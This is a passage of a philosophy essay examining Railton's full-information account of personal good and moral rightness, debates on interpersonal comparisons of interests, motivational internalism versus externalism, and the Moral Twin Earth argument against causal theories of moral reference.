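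Railton gives A+ unlimited imagination instead of requiring him to live all these lives. Whether this answers Sobel depends on whether imagination can replace experience. Imagination often seems good enough for choices within a familiar way of life. Lonnie can understand that clear liquids would make him feel better without ever having been cured by them. It is much less clear that anyone could imagine what it is like to have a completely different character.

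Rosati thinks the idea of an advisor who could do this may be incoherent. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains the problem by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream will have the same tastes afterwards, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to take on such different characters that it might have no personality of its own on which to base a preference between them.

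Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that her argument applies only to theories that require *full* information. A more modest theory could appeal to what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. This would be enough for Lonnie, who needs to learn only a few facts about dehydration. But a person's limitations would then restrict what could count as good for them. Someone who could not understand what a more sympathetic life was like might never want it under these conditions, even if growing into it would make them much happier.

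Railton has another possible reply. He suggests that if we had a general theory of how people's desires change with their beliefs, we could apply it directly to the facts about A without mentioning A+. It would then not matter whether A+ could exist. But nobody has such a theory, and it might not produce a ranking either if some lives are too different to be compared from any single point of view.

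Sobel's last objection is that an idealized self who was used to perfect knowledge might judge that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as a person might despise the life they would have after severe brain damage, even if that life would be contented. It would be absurd to infer that death is good for everyone whose idealized self would feel this way.

For Railton, the verdict is only a sign of what is good for the person. He can therefore say that the contempt comes from the idealization and does not reveal any interest of the ordinary person's, much as a thermometer that heats the water gives the wrong temperature. This reply is harder to make if the verdict itself creates the good. But Railton then needs a way to tell distorted verdicts from merely unwelcome ones. Without the perturbation theory he says is needed, a person could dismiss any advice they disliked by blaming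 the idealization.

### Whether people must care about the advice

Rosati's other main objection is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor has to feel empathy, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what her advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

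Railton's framing of his question handles the pie case, because A+ has to imagine being in A's place, and a person who hates chocolate would not enjoy the pie. The woman's case is harder, because understanding her friends may change what her advisor cares about. Even so, the advisor has to say what it would want for itself in her position. It might recommend tact only because she would otherwise lose friends whose company she enjoys, and she can appreciate that reason without any empathy.

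Railton also thinks that people usually care about this kind of advice. Someone who wonders whether a desire is good for them will typically worry less if they learn that they would still support it with full information, and more if they learn that they would not. He accepts that this reaction may be psychological rather than required by reason. Norlin points out that it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them.

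The connection Rosati insists on is part of the appeal of theories like Railton's. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) points out that it helps explain why people take an interest in their own good. A philosopher who denies the connection could say that people have a separate desire for whatever is good for them, but then it would be unclear why anyone should have it. Sarch (2010) argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for the connection succeeds. If he is right, her objection to Railton loses its main premise. But Railton would also lose one reason for consulting A+, since a theory like Boyd's can specify what people need without appeal to what anyone would want.

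Rosati also argues that full-information theories cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motivations. Someone may have an ideal of being patient but be irritable in almost everything they do. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivations. The woman who embarrasses her friends might already wish she were kinder, and her advisor would then have to take that wish into account. This answers Rosati for people who have such ideals, but not for someone who has never wanted to be different.

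### Zhuang's trilemma

In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) criticizes Railton's account of things that are good for a person in themselves. He imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, although it has only boring news. David does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is good for him in itself, so that his idealized self would want him to go. Zhuang asks how anyone else could know this, and argues that every answer counts against Railton's analysis.

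If nobody else can know what is good for David, Zhuang thinks it must rest on personal desires that the theory leaves unexplained. What is good for David would then be whatever he thinks is good for him, and the theory would be circular. If others know it because David is already a fan of music, his good depends on his present state of mind and so is not independent of him. This answer would also leave out people who have never heard music but would love it. If others know it because David would become a fan once he was fully informed, it is unclear why that should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears music.

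Railton has a fairly good reply to each of these objections. His independence condition allows facts to exist even if nobody has good reason to believe in them, so our ignorance about David does not make the theory circular. Zhuang anticipates this reply and answers that the unexplained desires would remain. But David's temperament, history and nervous system may explain them in a way nobody has discovered yet.

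The objection about present states rests on mistaking independence from David's *opinions* for independence from his *mind*. Being a fan of music is a psychological fact about David, but he can be wrong about it, as people are when they buy a season ticket and never use it. Railton asks what would be good for David as he actually is, including his ability to acquire new tastes. Suppose David feels nothing about music now. His idealized self has no reason to send him to stand in the crowd if he would be bored all evening, but going would be good for him if he would begin to enjoy himself after ten minutes.

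Zhuang is more persuasive about why Lonnie's case seems so easy. We are confident about what Lonnie-Plus would recommend because nearly everyone wants to be healthy, and we assume Lonnie does too. Zhuang thinks this shared interest leads us to believe, mistakenly, that we can learn what Lonnie-Plus would want from the theory itself. When people differ, as they do about music, the theory describes what would make something good for a person but is much less help in finding out which things are good for them. The quickest way for David to find out may be to try something and see how he feels, as Lonnie did with 7-Up.

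## Railton on moral rightness and the agreement it still needs

Knowing what is good for each person does not settle what to do when one person's good conflicts with another's. Railton therefore gives a separate account of moral rightness in the fourth part of his 1986 paper. This account allows people's idealized selves to want very different lives, but it relies on fully informed people agreeing about how much one person's interests matter compared with another's.

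### Rationality from a social point of view

Railton starts with a nonmoral "ought". A roof collapses under snow, and someone explains that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes. This "ought" states a fact, because builders want roofs to stay up and engineers can work out how big the rafters have to be. It also helps explain the collapse. Moral "oughts" could work the same way if they had a similar standard.

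Railton looks for a standard of moral rightness by asking what is distinctive about moral evaluation. It mostly concerns conduct that affects several people's interests, and it does not always favor the strongest or most prestigious person. He concludes that moral norms reflect what is rational from a "social point of view", which is impartial but equally concerned with everyone affected. A policy is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. The interests that count are people's objective interests, which depend on what their idealized selves would want for them.

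Kantians and utilitarians could both accept that morality is rationality from a social point of view, because each would apply their own theory of rationality. Railton takes rationality to be the efficient pursuit of ends, so for him the right policy is the one that does most for everyone's objective interests. He admits that his argument "presupposes and purports to defend a particular substantive moral theory". The theory is a form of consequentialism in which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total benefit after subtracting harms. Unlike classical utilitarianism, it does not assume that happiness, or any other single good, underlies all interests.

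A Kantian could know every effect of a policy and still reject Railton's theory, just as they could reject Boyd's consequentialism. Railton calls his definitions "reforming" and accepts that nobody can prove a definition. He thinks we should judge definitions by whether they capture recognizable notions of goodness and rightness and help us build good empirical theories. If his theory is correct, the fully informed Kantian is mistaken. Railton's realism can therefore be true even if the dispute between moral theories persists, as long as there is a fact about which policy does most for everyone's interests.

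### How neglected interests change norms

Lonnie felt worse when he drank milk, which helped him learn what was good for him. Railton thinks societies can learn in a roughly similar way. A society that discounts a group's interests creates a potential for dissatisfaction and unrest. It may have no visible effect for a long time, because the group's members have grown up not wanting what would benefit them, live too far apart to organize, or fear repression. If they gain resources or realize that change is possible, they and their allies can press for norms that take more account of their interests. Railton's examples include rebellions against the feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining.

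The people involved need not be trying to make society more just. Railton draws on social history to observe that much unrest began when long-suffering groups lost customary rights and wanted them back. Their resistance still contributed to new arrangements that gave more weight to their interests. Groups also won concessions in very hierarchical societies, so the mechanism does not depend on democracy.

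It does not depend on anyone believing that the society is unjust, either. If a society neglects some people's interests but everyone thinks it is just, Railton expects alienation, low morale and weakening authority to appear before opinions change. These effects can then help explain why people come to think the society unjust.

The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) objects that unrest seems to depend heavily on what people believe. Members of a dominant religion may feel oppressed when they lose their privileges, and cause unrest because their society is becoming fairer. Railton can accept this example, since he says that other mechanisms also affect norms and that some push toward excluding people. But it makes unrest hard to use as evidence, because we would need to know a group's objective interests to tell whether it is neglected or resentful. That is fairly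 easy when people are hungry or beaten, and much harder when they complain about status.

The post also points out that many ordinary wrongs, such as taking a co-worker's lunch from the refrigerator, have little to do with unrest over unjust institutions. This objection is weaker, because the mechanism is meant to explain how norms develop, not what makes each act wrong. Railton expects norms to come closest to social rationality where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm others. His clearest examples are norms against theft, aggression and breaking promises. He expects slower and less stable progress on slavery, caste, the position of women and duties to strangers, where power is often unequal or the benefits of cooperation are hard to see.

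Railton suggests at most an uneven long-run trend toward including groups that can mobilize, not steady progress toward what is right. He thinks some circumstances would produce the opposite trend. Plantation slavery in the New World, one of the most brutal systems of exclusion, appeared late in history and lasted for centuries. Children and future generations cannot mobilize, so they depend on other people to adopt their interests.

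Railton claims that contemporary moral theory, and to a surprising degree public moral argument, no longer limits moral concern to any group narrower than the human species. In a footnote, he restricts this claim to the societies with the most developed empirical science and remarks that a moral realist is not "committed to worldwide consensus."

Railton acknowledges that the historical evidence is also too coarse to distinguish his theory from close rivals, such as the view that rightness depends partly on how benefits are distributed.

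### Adding up different people's interests

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies that affect only Ivy, Omar and Lena. The scores in this invented example show how well each policy would serve each person's objective interests.

| Policy | Ivy | Omar | Lena | Total if Ivy counts at 1 | Total if Ivy counts at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 14.5 |

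If we add the scores, Y gets 13 and X gets 12, so Y is right. Ivy's idealized self may still prefer X, which would be much better for her. She need not disagree with the others about morality, because she can accept that Y is right and wish that it weren't. This is why Railton doesn't need agreement on ends.

But the totals mean something only if a point for Ivy represents as much benefit as a point for Omar. We could learn from Ivy's preferences, including her preferences between gambles, how much more she wants one thing than another, but not how her wants compare with Omar's. We could multiply all her scores by 1.5 and describe her preferences just as accurately, but X would then win by 16 to 14.5. Counting everyone's interests equally doesn't solve this problem, since we first have to know which of their interests are equal.

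Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish two kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison is about whether one person is better off than another, while a unit comparison is about whether a change would benefit one person more than another change would benefit someone else. Choosing the policy with the larger total requires only unit comparisons. Moving from X to Y takes 5 points from Ivy and gives Omar and Lena 3 each. If *w* is the weight on Ivy's interests, Y is right when 5*w* < 6, or *w* < 1.2.

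In footnote 31, Railton says that he needs "a rather strong thesis of interpersonal comparison". He imagines people asking themselves whether having one interest satisfied if they were, say, Ivy would matter more to them than having another satisfied if they were Omar. He assumes that, with full and vivid information, their answers would be "relatively determinate and stable across individuals".

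Railton therefore assumes some agreement among idealized agents. This assumption is weaker than the convergence thesis, because people can agree about who would gain more from a policy without agreeing about what is right. Even a selfish person could honestly say who would gain more without wanting to help anyone. But if fully informed people gave very different answers, it is unclear what would make X or Y the right policy.

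### Whether fully informed people would compare alike

Some comparisons between people are obvious. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a donor whose five dollars provide a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. The donor loses far less than the child can expect to gain, and it is hard to believe that any fully informed person would deny this. Railton adds that people already make a similar but somewhat weaker comparison within their own lives when they choose between options that would change what they want. If city life would give Nora new tastes, she has to compare satisfying those with satisfying the tastes she would have in the village. This shows that people can make such comparisons, but not that different people would make them in the same way.

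The economist John Harsanyi made an assumption much like Railton's. According to Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Harsanyi imagines spectators who picture themselves as various people and rank their possible lives. He assumes that all spectators share the same ranking, and he derives comparisons between people from it. Preferences about being one person or another are now called "extended preferences". For example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish, but Makena may also have a preference between being herself eating meat and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Makena could never actually be Laurence, but Greaves and Lederman think the preference still makes sense, just as we can sensibly say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

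One argument for expecting everyone to have the same extended preferences is that people want different things because of their different genes, upbringings and other causes. If the description of each life includes all these causes, there may seem to be nothing left that could make two spectators rank the lives differently. The philosopher John Broome answers that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose a woman raised by musicians thinks it would be worse to be Omar and go deaf than to be Ivy and lose the use of her legs. Even if she learns all about Omar's upbringing, her own may still affect how she compares the two lives.

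Broome sees no reason why different people should have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman also reject Harsanyi's claim that "fully informed and rational" people would share them, at least if those words have their usual, fairly minimal meaning. Railton also uses the words in a fairly minimal way, since he thinks reason does not determine a person's ends.

Railton might reply that a spectator who imagines being Omar has to imagine caring about what Omar cares about, so the musicians' daughter should set aside her own feelings about deafness. This would help spectators agree about what matters most to Omar, but they would still have to decide how much it matters compared with what matters to Ivy. Suppose Ivy feels every success and failure intensely, while Omar is calm about nearly everything. One fully informed spectator might conclude that Ivy has more at stake, while another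 might think that she is merely more excitable and that Omar has just as much to lose.

Agreement about weights might not be enough either. A spectator could accept that Ivy's interests count at 1.5 and still favor Y because it does more for Omar and Lena, who would get very little under X. Railton's maximizing standard would make this spectator wrong about which policy is right. But Railton has little evidence favoring that standard over a partly distributive one, since he admits that the historical trends fit both.

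### When idealized judges disagree about the weights

Now suppose that one idealized judge gives Ivy's interests a weight of 1 and another gives them a weight of 1.5, so they disagree about which policy is right. Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) studies a general version of this problem for theories on which the preferences of idealized people constitute the moral facts. Adler includes Railton's theory, citing a 1995 formula on which an act is wrong if "we the people", fully informed and considering everyone's well-being impartially, would disapprove of allowing it.

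One possible response is that it is indeterminate whether X or Y is right. Adler proves a result that points toward this response. He assumes that there are at least three options and that idealized judges might rank them in any way. He also requires the moral ranking to respect unanimous preferences, treat all the judges equally, and compare any two options without reference to the others. Only the "Unanimity Rule" meets these conditions. It says that one option is at least as good as another if and only if every judge ranks it at least as high. Under this rule, neither X nor Y is better and they are not equally good, because the two judges rank them in opposite orders.

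Majority voting avoids some of this indeterminacy, but it can produce cycles. If three judges rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Judges who differed only about Ivy's weight could not produce such a cycle, but what is right would then depend on how many of them gave her a weight above 1.2, which seems strange.

Even if the weights are indeterminate, many comparisons between policies may still have an answer. Suppose a third policy, Z, gives Ivy 2 points and Omar and Lena 7 each. It beats X by 16 to 12 if Ivy counts at 1, and by 17 to 16 if she counts at 1.5. Both judges therefore think Z is better than X, although it gives Ivy 6 fewer points. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) proposes a model in which some comparisons between people have an answer and others don't, and argues that it fits people's intuitions.

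Slavery would remain wrong on any plausible weighting. If a planter gains 10 points from a plantation on which 50 enslaved people each lose 20, a judge could favor the plantation only by weighting the planter's interests more than 100 times as heavily as anyone else's. But Railton needs some limits on the weights. If idealized judges could give a person any positive weight at all, one policy would be definitely better than another only if it was worse for nobody. His theory would then condemn very little, since most injustices benefit someone.

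Greaves and Lederman think this is a serious danger for theories that base comparisons on extended preferences. They argue that such a theory must accept massive incomparability between people, contradict people's preferences about their own lives, or make the connection between preferences and well-being unattractively holistic. Railton can respect people's own idealized preferences by letting each person's idealized self rank that person's options and asking other judges only for the weights. How much incomparability he must then accept depends on how far the judges' weights differ, which nobody has measured.

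Another response is to make rightness relative, so that Y is right relative to one judge and X relative to the other. The judges agree about what X and Y would do to Ivy, Omar and Lena, and differ only in their attitudes. This kind of relativity is unlike that of milk, which can be good for an underfed person and bad for a dehydrated one because it affects them differently. If rightness depended on the judges' attitudes, it would no longer be stance-independent. Railton also meant his standard to include everyone, and Adler reports that he takes the "we" in his 1995 formula to mean people in general.

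A realist could instead say that Ivy's interests have a true weight, and that at least one judge is wrong about it. The judges' answers would then be evidence of that weight, just as Railton thinks an idealized self's choice is only a sign of what is good for a person. Adler points out that if idealized people's preferences were only evidence of the moral facts, some of them might have special expertise. But both judges here have all the non-moral information and reason equally well, so neither seems to have better access to the truth.

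It is also hard to say what would make a particular weight the true one. A hedonist could try to compare people's brain states, but Railton does not assume that one good underlies all interests. History would not reveal the weight either, because the unrest a group causes depends on its size and resources as well as how much it is losing. Railton believes in moral facts partly because they help to explain what happens, and it is difficult to see what a weight of 1.3 would explain that 1.1 would not.

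Railton's best response therefore seems to be to accept some indeterminacy. He claims only that the comparisons are "relatively" determinate, and he leaves open whether every moral judgment is true or false. He would have to accept that there is no right choice between X and Y. He could still say that Z is better than X and that the plantation is wrong, as long as idealized people would not differ too widely about how much each person's interests count.

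## Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Ivy's idealized self can accept that policy Y is right and still prefer X, which is better for her. Almost any philosopher could accept this if she had some desire for Y and a stronger desire for X. Railton goes further and allows that she might know Y is right without desiring it at all. This is motivational externalism, the view that someone can know what is right and have no desire or reason to do it.

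Internalists think there is a necessary connection between judging an act right and having some motivation to do it. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) distinguishes a strong version of this view from a weak one. R. M. Hare held the strong version, that anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it. Michael Smith holds the weak version, which makes an exception for people who are practically irrational, for example because of despair or weakness of will.

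This dispute matters to realists because internalism, combined with Hume's premise that motivation requires a desire, appears to imply that moral judgments are not beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) lists several philosophers who reject Hume's premise and think a moral belief can itself motivate. Externalists can keep Hume's premise and reject internalism instead.

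Externalism also means that idealized agents who want different things may still agree on every moral fact.

### Knave, the amoralist and Boyd's indifferent minds

Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who breaks his word, cheats or steals whenever it suits him. Railton supposes that this man, whom he calls Knave, accepts Hume's theory that justice is a virtue directed at the general welfare. Knave grants that his attitude is unjust and asks why he should care. He regards religious ideas as fictions that prey on weak minds, but he does not think this about justice. He thinks moralists have told myths about justice, such as that it is its own reward, and about wealth, such as that the rich are unhappy. He still does not doubt that justice and wealth exist.

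Knave relies on the difference between people who are just and people who merely have that reputation. If he wanted to bribe a judge, he would avoid an honest one whom everyone wrongly thought corrupt. This counts against the suspicion an internalist may have that when Knave calls his attitude unjust, he means only that other people would call it that. The internalist can still insist that Knave is only judging what serves the general welfare, and that a moral judgment requires something more. The two sides would then agree about everything Knave knows and wants, but disagree about whether any of his beliefs is a moral one.

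Railton does not think Knave's indifference excuses him, and he defends this by comparing morality with logic. Suppose a man has confused two old acquaintances and so has contradictory beliefs about one of them. Searching his memory for the mistake might be a waste of his time, but the beliefs still cannot both be true. Similarly, Railton thinks it can be true that someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would not serve their ends or interests. If duties applied only to people with a reason to fulfill them, anyone could escape a duty by having knavish desires.

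Many people feel that a duty is hardly a duty if it gives a person no reason to act. Railton accepts this as a limitation of his theory. But he doubts that we would think more highly of morality if someone proved that it served the ends of even the most repugnant person.

Brink's amoralist sincerely judges that he ought to keep a promise, for instance, but has no motivation to keep it, although he is neither depressed nor weak-willed. The example does not depend on Hume's theory of justice or any other. In a review of Brink's 1989 book, Silverstein says that Brink denies any conceptual connection between moral claims and either motivation or reasons for action. The amoralist can therefore ask what reason he has to be moral. Brink considers this a fair question, but someone who thinks that every duty includes a reason has to consider it confused.

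Because internalists claim that amoralists are impossible, a single conceivable case would refute them. Actual cases are hard to identify, since a person with a very weak desire to keep a promise may behave exactly like a person with none. Philosophers also disagree about what is conceivable. Lenman's *The Externalist and the Amoralist* mainly targets Brink's book. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* argues that such examples give internalists no reason even to modify their view.

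Boyd is an externalist too, since he allows that a nonhuman mind could know what is good for people and be indifferent to it. He thinks naturalists can't easily deny that a human could be indifferent as well. Naturalists usually explain the apparently close connection between morality and reasons by saying that psychologically normal people care to some extent about what is good for others. Boyd thinks this explanation is basically right but incomplete.

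### Why indifferent people often judge badly

Many philosophers feel that people who are indifferent to morality do not fully understand it. Internalists say such people have missed a necessary connection between goodness and reasons for action. Boyd agrees that they usually have a cognitive deficit, but he compares it to a defect of perception.

Boyd's explanation relies on sympathy, by which he means the ability to imagine oneself in another person's situation. A nurse may realize that a patient who says he is fine is frightened, because she can imagine lying in his bed. Imagining this also distresses her, so she wants to help him. A colleague without sympathy might not want to help, and might not even notice his fear. Boyd thinks sympathy both informs and motivates normal humans in this way. People who lack it are therefore likely both to misjudge how well others are doing and not to care.

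This is a fact about human psychology, and other minds might work differently. Boyd allows that another kind of mind could assess moral facts without anything like sympathy, perhaps by applying a powerful theory of human psychology. He thinks some actual people, such as certain sociopaths and con artists, may already do this. For example, a swindler who preys on lonely widows has to know what they need.

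Boyd's account suggests that idealization could separate knowledge from concern, though he does not discuss idealization here. Ordinary people who don't care about others tend to lack information about them, and idealization would provide that information. Whether they then came to care might depend on how they received it. If it came as a list of facts, they could presumably learn all of it and remain indifferent. Railton requires full information to be vivid, so a person would have to imagine other people's lives in detail. This might lead someone to care if they have an ordinary capacity for sympathy but rarely use it. It would do less for someone who lacks that capacity, and Railton accepts that a man could learn vividly what his victims suffer and remain cruel.

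### Smith's objection from good people

Smith's best-known objection to externalism, in *The Moral Problem*, rests on the claim that when a good and strong-willed person changes their mind about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) discusses someone who has always voted for a libertarian party but becomes motivated to vote for the social democrats when a friend convinces them that it is right to do so.

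Internalists can explain the voter's new motivation by the new judgment. Externalists have to add a desire, which Smith thinks creates a dilemma. The voter's existing desire to vote for the libertarians would not lead them to switch parties. A general desire to do whatever is right would, but Smith denies that good people get all their moral motivation from such a desire.

Philosophers call the general desire to do what is right *de dicto*, because the idea of rightness is part of what the person wants. A *de re* desire to do what is right is a desire to do something the person believes is right, such as helping a friend, and it need not involve the idea of rightness. The difference is like that between wanting to own a sailboat, no matter which one, and wanting a particular sailboat in the harbor.

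Smith says that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. Someone who helped their children or friends only because they wanted to do the right thing would have "a fetish or moral vice". His example is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right. This man has what Bernard Williams called "one thought too many".

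In many cases, externalists do not have to describe good people this way, which makes the objection less serious. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, imagines a woman who wants to help people in need and thinks that doing so is right. She refuses to give money to beggars because she believes they will spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that she should give, and her existing desire to help people in need moves her to do it. The new information changes both her judgment and her motivation, and she needs no general desire to do what is right.

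The harder case is a person who changes their mind about what *makes* acts right. Suppose the woman has thought that giving is right only if it helps people to support themselves, and now decides that meeting people's needs is what matters. Strandberg suggests that she probably already had some desire to meet people's needs, which she now directs toward the beggars because of her new view. The libertarian voter may likewise have cared about poor people all along. This leaves only people whose new moral view is unconnected to anything they already want. Strandberg accepts that externalists may need a *de dicto* desire to explain their motivation, but he does not find this implausible. Someone who reliably recognizes what makes acts right would not need to change their mind about it, so the remaining cases involve people who are good only in the sense that they try to do what they believe is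 right.

Bosco describes another explanation, which James Dreier proposed in 2000. A good person may have a second-order desire, a desire to *want* whatever is right. When the voter becomes convinced that poor people deserve more help, this desire leads them to care about poor people directly. In the same way, someone might set out to acquire a taste for opera and end up loving it for its own sake.

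### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

Lillehammer denies that there is usually anything wrong with a *de dicto* desire to do what is right. He describes a woman who goes to a party when she is tired of her husband and indifferent to his feelings. She meets someone charming and is close to starting an affair, but she believes it would be wrong, and her general desire to do what is right stops her. In another example, a father discovers that his son is a murderer. He informs the police because he thinks it is right, although he knows that the boy will be executed as a result. It would be strange to say that a better father would have had a direct desire to send his son to his death.

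These cases are persuasive because direct concern would have either failed or led to the wrong act. They do not show that a man should save his wife out of duty, but externalists need not claim this. According to Bosco, Sigrun Svavarsdóttir points out that a good person can want to be moral as one concern among several. The man can love his wife and also want to do what is right.

Bosco adds that people do not usually object to similar desires outside morality. Someone who takes up swimming because they want to do whatever is good for their health does not seem to have a fetish about health. The comparison has limits, since a wife, unlike a person's health, can feel hurt that someone cares about her only as a means. Still, it shows that a general desire of this kind isn't objectionable in itself.

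Lillehammer also turns the charge of fetishism against Smith, suggesting that it would be a fetish to be motivated by one's moral judgments whatever they are. On Smith's view, a person who judges an act right but feels no motivation to do it is irrational, however bad the judgment is. Suppose someone comes to believe that morality requires drowning disabled babies, but has no desire to do it. Smith would have to call this person irrational, while most of us would be relieved that they lacked the desire.

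Externalists can also question how much Smith's own view explains. Perhaps we call people good and strong-willed only if their moral judgments reliably motivate them. The reliable connection between moral judgment and motivation would then follow from how we use those words. Bosco reports Alexander Miller's related argument that if the connection is merely a conceptual truth, internalism explains it no better than externalism does.

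These replies defeat the claim that externalists must misdescribe good people. They do not prove that externalism is true, because an internalist can still deny that the amoralist makes real moral judgments. But even if Smith is right about good people, idealized agents in Railton's sense need not be motivated in the same way, because someone can be fully informed and skilled at fitting means to ends without being good.

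### What wishes reveal about moral beliefs

Working out what idealized agents would want is different from working out what they would believe to be right, unless internalism is true. It therefore matters whether proposals such as Yudkowsky's extrapolate people's wishes or their moral beliefs.

Suppose ten fully informed people live upstream of a village whose wells have run dry, and must decide whether to release water from their reservoir. If externalism is true, all ten might believe that they ought to release it, although only six want to. Someone who looked only at their wishes might conclude that they disagreed about morality. Shared wishes can also hide moral disagreement. The same ten people might all want to hold a noisy festival that terrifies the farm animals, although five believe it is wrong.

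If internalism is true, people's wishes are better evidence of their moral beliefs. Idealized agents make no errors of reasoning, so if the practical irrationality Smith has in mind is such an error, all ten would have at least some desire to release the water. Similarly, in his 2024 paper, Smith expects people's desires to change as they reason about what is desirable and revise their beliefs in response to arguments.

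But moral motivation can be weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers reject the idea that it ordinarily overrides a person's other motives. Vera, one of the ten, might have a desire of strength 2 to release the water because she believes it is right, and a desire of strength 5 to keep it for her orchard. A record of what she wants on balance would not reveal her moral belief, even if internalism is true. To infer the belief from her desires, an observer would have to find the weaker one and establish that it came from a moral judgment rather than, say, pity.

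## Whether the parties to a lasting disagreement share a subject

When Vera and her neighbors ask whether they ought to release the water, they presumably all mean the same thing by "ought". That is harder to assume about two groups of idealized agents who would never agree on what "good" applies to. An American who says that biscuits go well with gravy does not contradict a Briton who denies it, because the American means a soft bread roll and the Briton means a cookie. If no information or argument would bring the two groups to apply "good" to the same things, perhaps they too are using the same word to talk about different subjects. If so, a realist could no longer say that one group is right about the moral facts and the other is wrong.

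People who accept the convergence thesis can simply say that two groups share a subject if they would apply the word to the same things once fully informed. Realists who reject the thesis, as McGrath does, need another way to explain how the groups share a subject. *Normative realism* examines whether they can provide one, using Boyd's theory of reference as its main example, and concludes that this is harder than many realists have supposed.

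### Causal regulation

Boyd's theory builds on work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. On an older view, a name refers to whoever fits the description people associate with it, so "Thales" refers to whichever Greek philosopher held that everything is water. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, points out that this would make it a necessary truth that Thales held this view, although he might have held another. On the causal theory, somebody gave Thales his name and others passed it on, each intending to use it for the same man. People can therefore talk about Thales even if they are wrong about what he believed.

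Putnam applied a similar idea to "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical structure, XYZ. This liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam thought that our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ, and that this was already true in 1750, before anyone knew the difference. If an Earth chemist says that Twin Earth has no water and an inhabitant says that it has plenty of "water", both are right.

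According to Boyd, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include recognizing easy cases, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts. H2O regulates our use of "water" in this way, because people who drink, boil and test it find out when they are wrong. An ancient philosopher who thought water was an element was still talking about the same stuff as a modern chemist.

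Boyd thinks "good" works like this too. Suppose a society believes that factory work is good for six-year-olds. If the children fall ill and never learn to read, people may notice and revise their view, and human needs will have helped correct their use of "good". On his view, two societies can refer to the same property even if they define "good" differently and share no method for settling their disputes, as long as that property regulates the word's use in both.

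### Moral Twin Earth

In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992) and several related papers, Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's example to test Boyd's theory. They imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use words that sound like "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, as we do. But different natural properties regulate these words on the two planets. On Earth they are consequentialist properties, which concern an action's results, and on Moral Twin Earth they are deontological properties, which concern duties that may hold whatever the results. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example that if maximizing happiness regulates our practice of praising actions on Earth, our word "right" refers to maximizing happiness.

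Suppose Elsa from Earth and Theo from Moral Twin Earth sit on a council that faces the choice in the psychologists' riot story, where many people will die unless the council punishes an innocent man. Elsa says that framing him is right, and Theo says that it isn't. If causal regulation is correct, Elsa is saying that framing the man has a certain consequentialist property, and Theo is saying that it lacks a certain deontological one. Both claims could be true. Horgan and Timmons think this misdescribes the case, because it seems much more natural to say that Elsa and Theo have a moral disagreement.

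Their argument runs as follows:

1. If causal regulation is true, a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So, if causal regulation is true, Elsa and Theo use "right" to refer to different properties.
4. If they refer to different properties, they do not really disagree.
5. They do really disagree.
6. So causal regulation is false.

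A realist could accept this conclusion about language and still believe in moral facts. But without causal regulation, the realist would need another explanation of how people who never agree can be talking about the same thing.

### Whether the appearance of disagreement is evidence

Some philosophers reply that we have no good reason to believe that Elsa and Theo disagree. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that our sense that they disagree is no evidence about what moral words mean. In Putnam's case, people use their own word to judge whether XYZ is water, but in Horgan and Timmons's case, they judge whether their word means the same as a word in a language they do not speak. Someone can be competent with "elm" without having any idea how a word in an unknown language must resemble it to have the same meaning.

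Dowell supports this with research on how children learn words. By the end of high school, the average child has learned about 60,000 words, many from a single encounter. Dowell imagines a blind child who recognizes water by its feel and taste and has found it only in bathtubs and sippy cups. This child can competently use "water" to ask for a drink, although identifying water this way might fail where another liquid felt and tasted the same. Children also learn moral words early. If competence with "right" required the ability to compare it with words in hypothetical languages, young children would need the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

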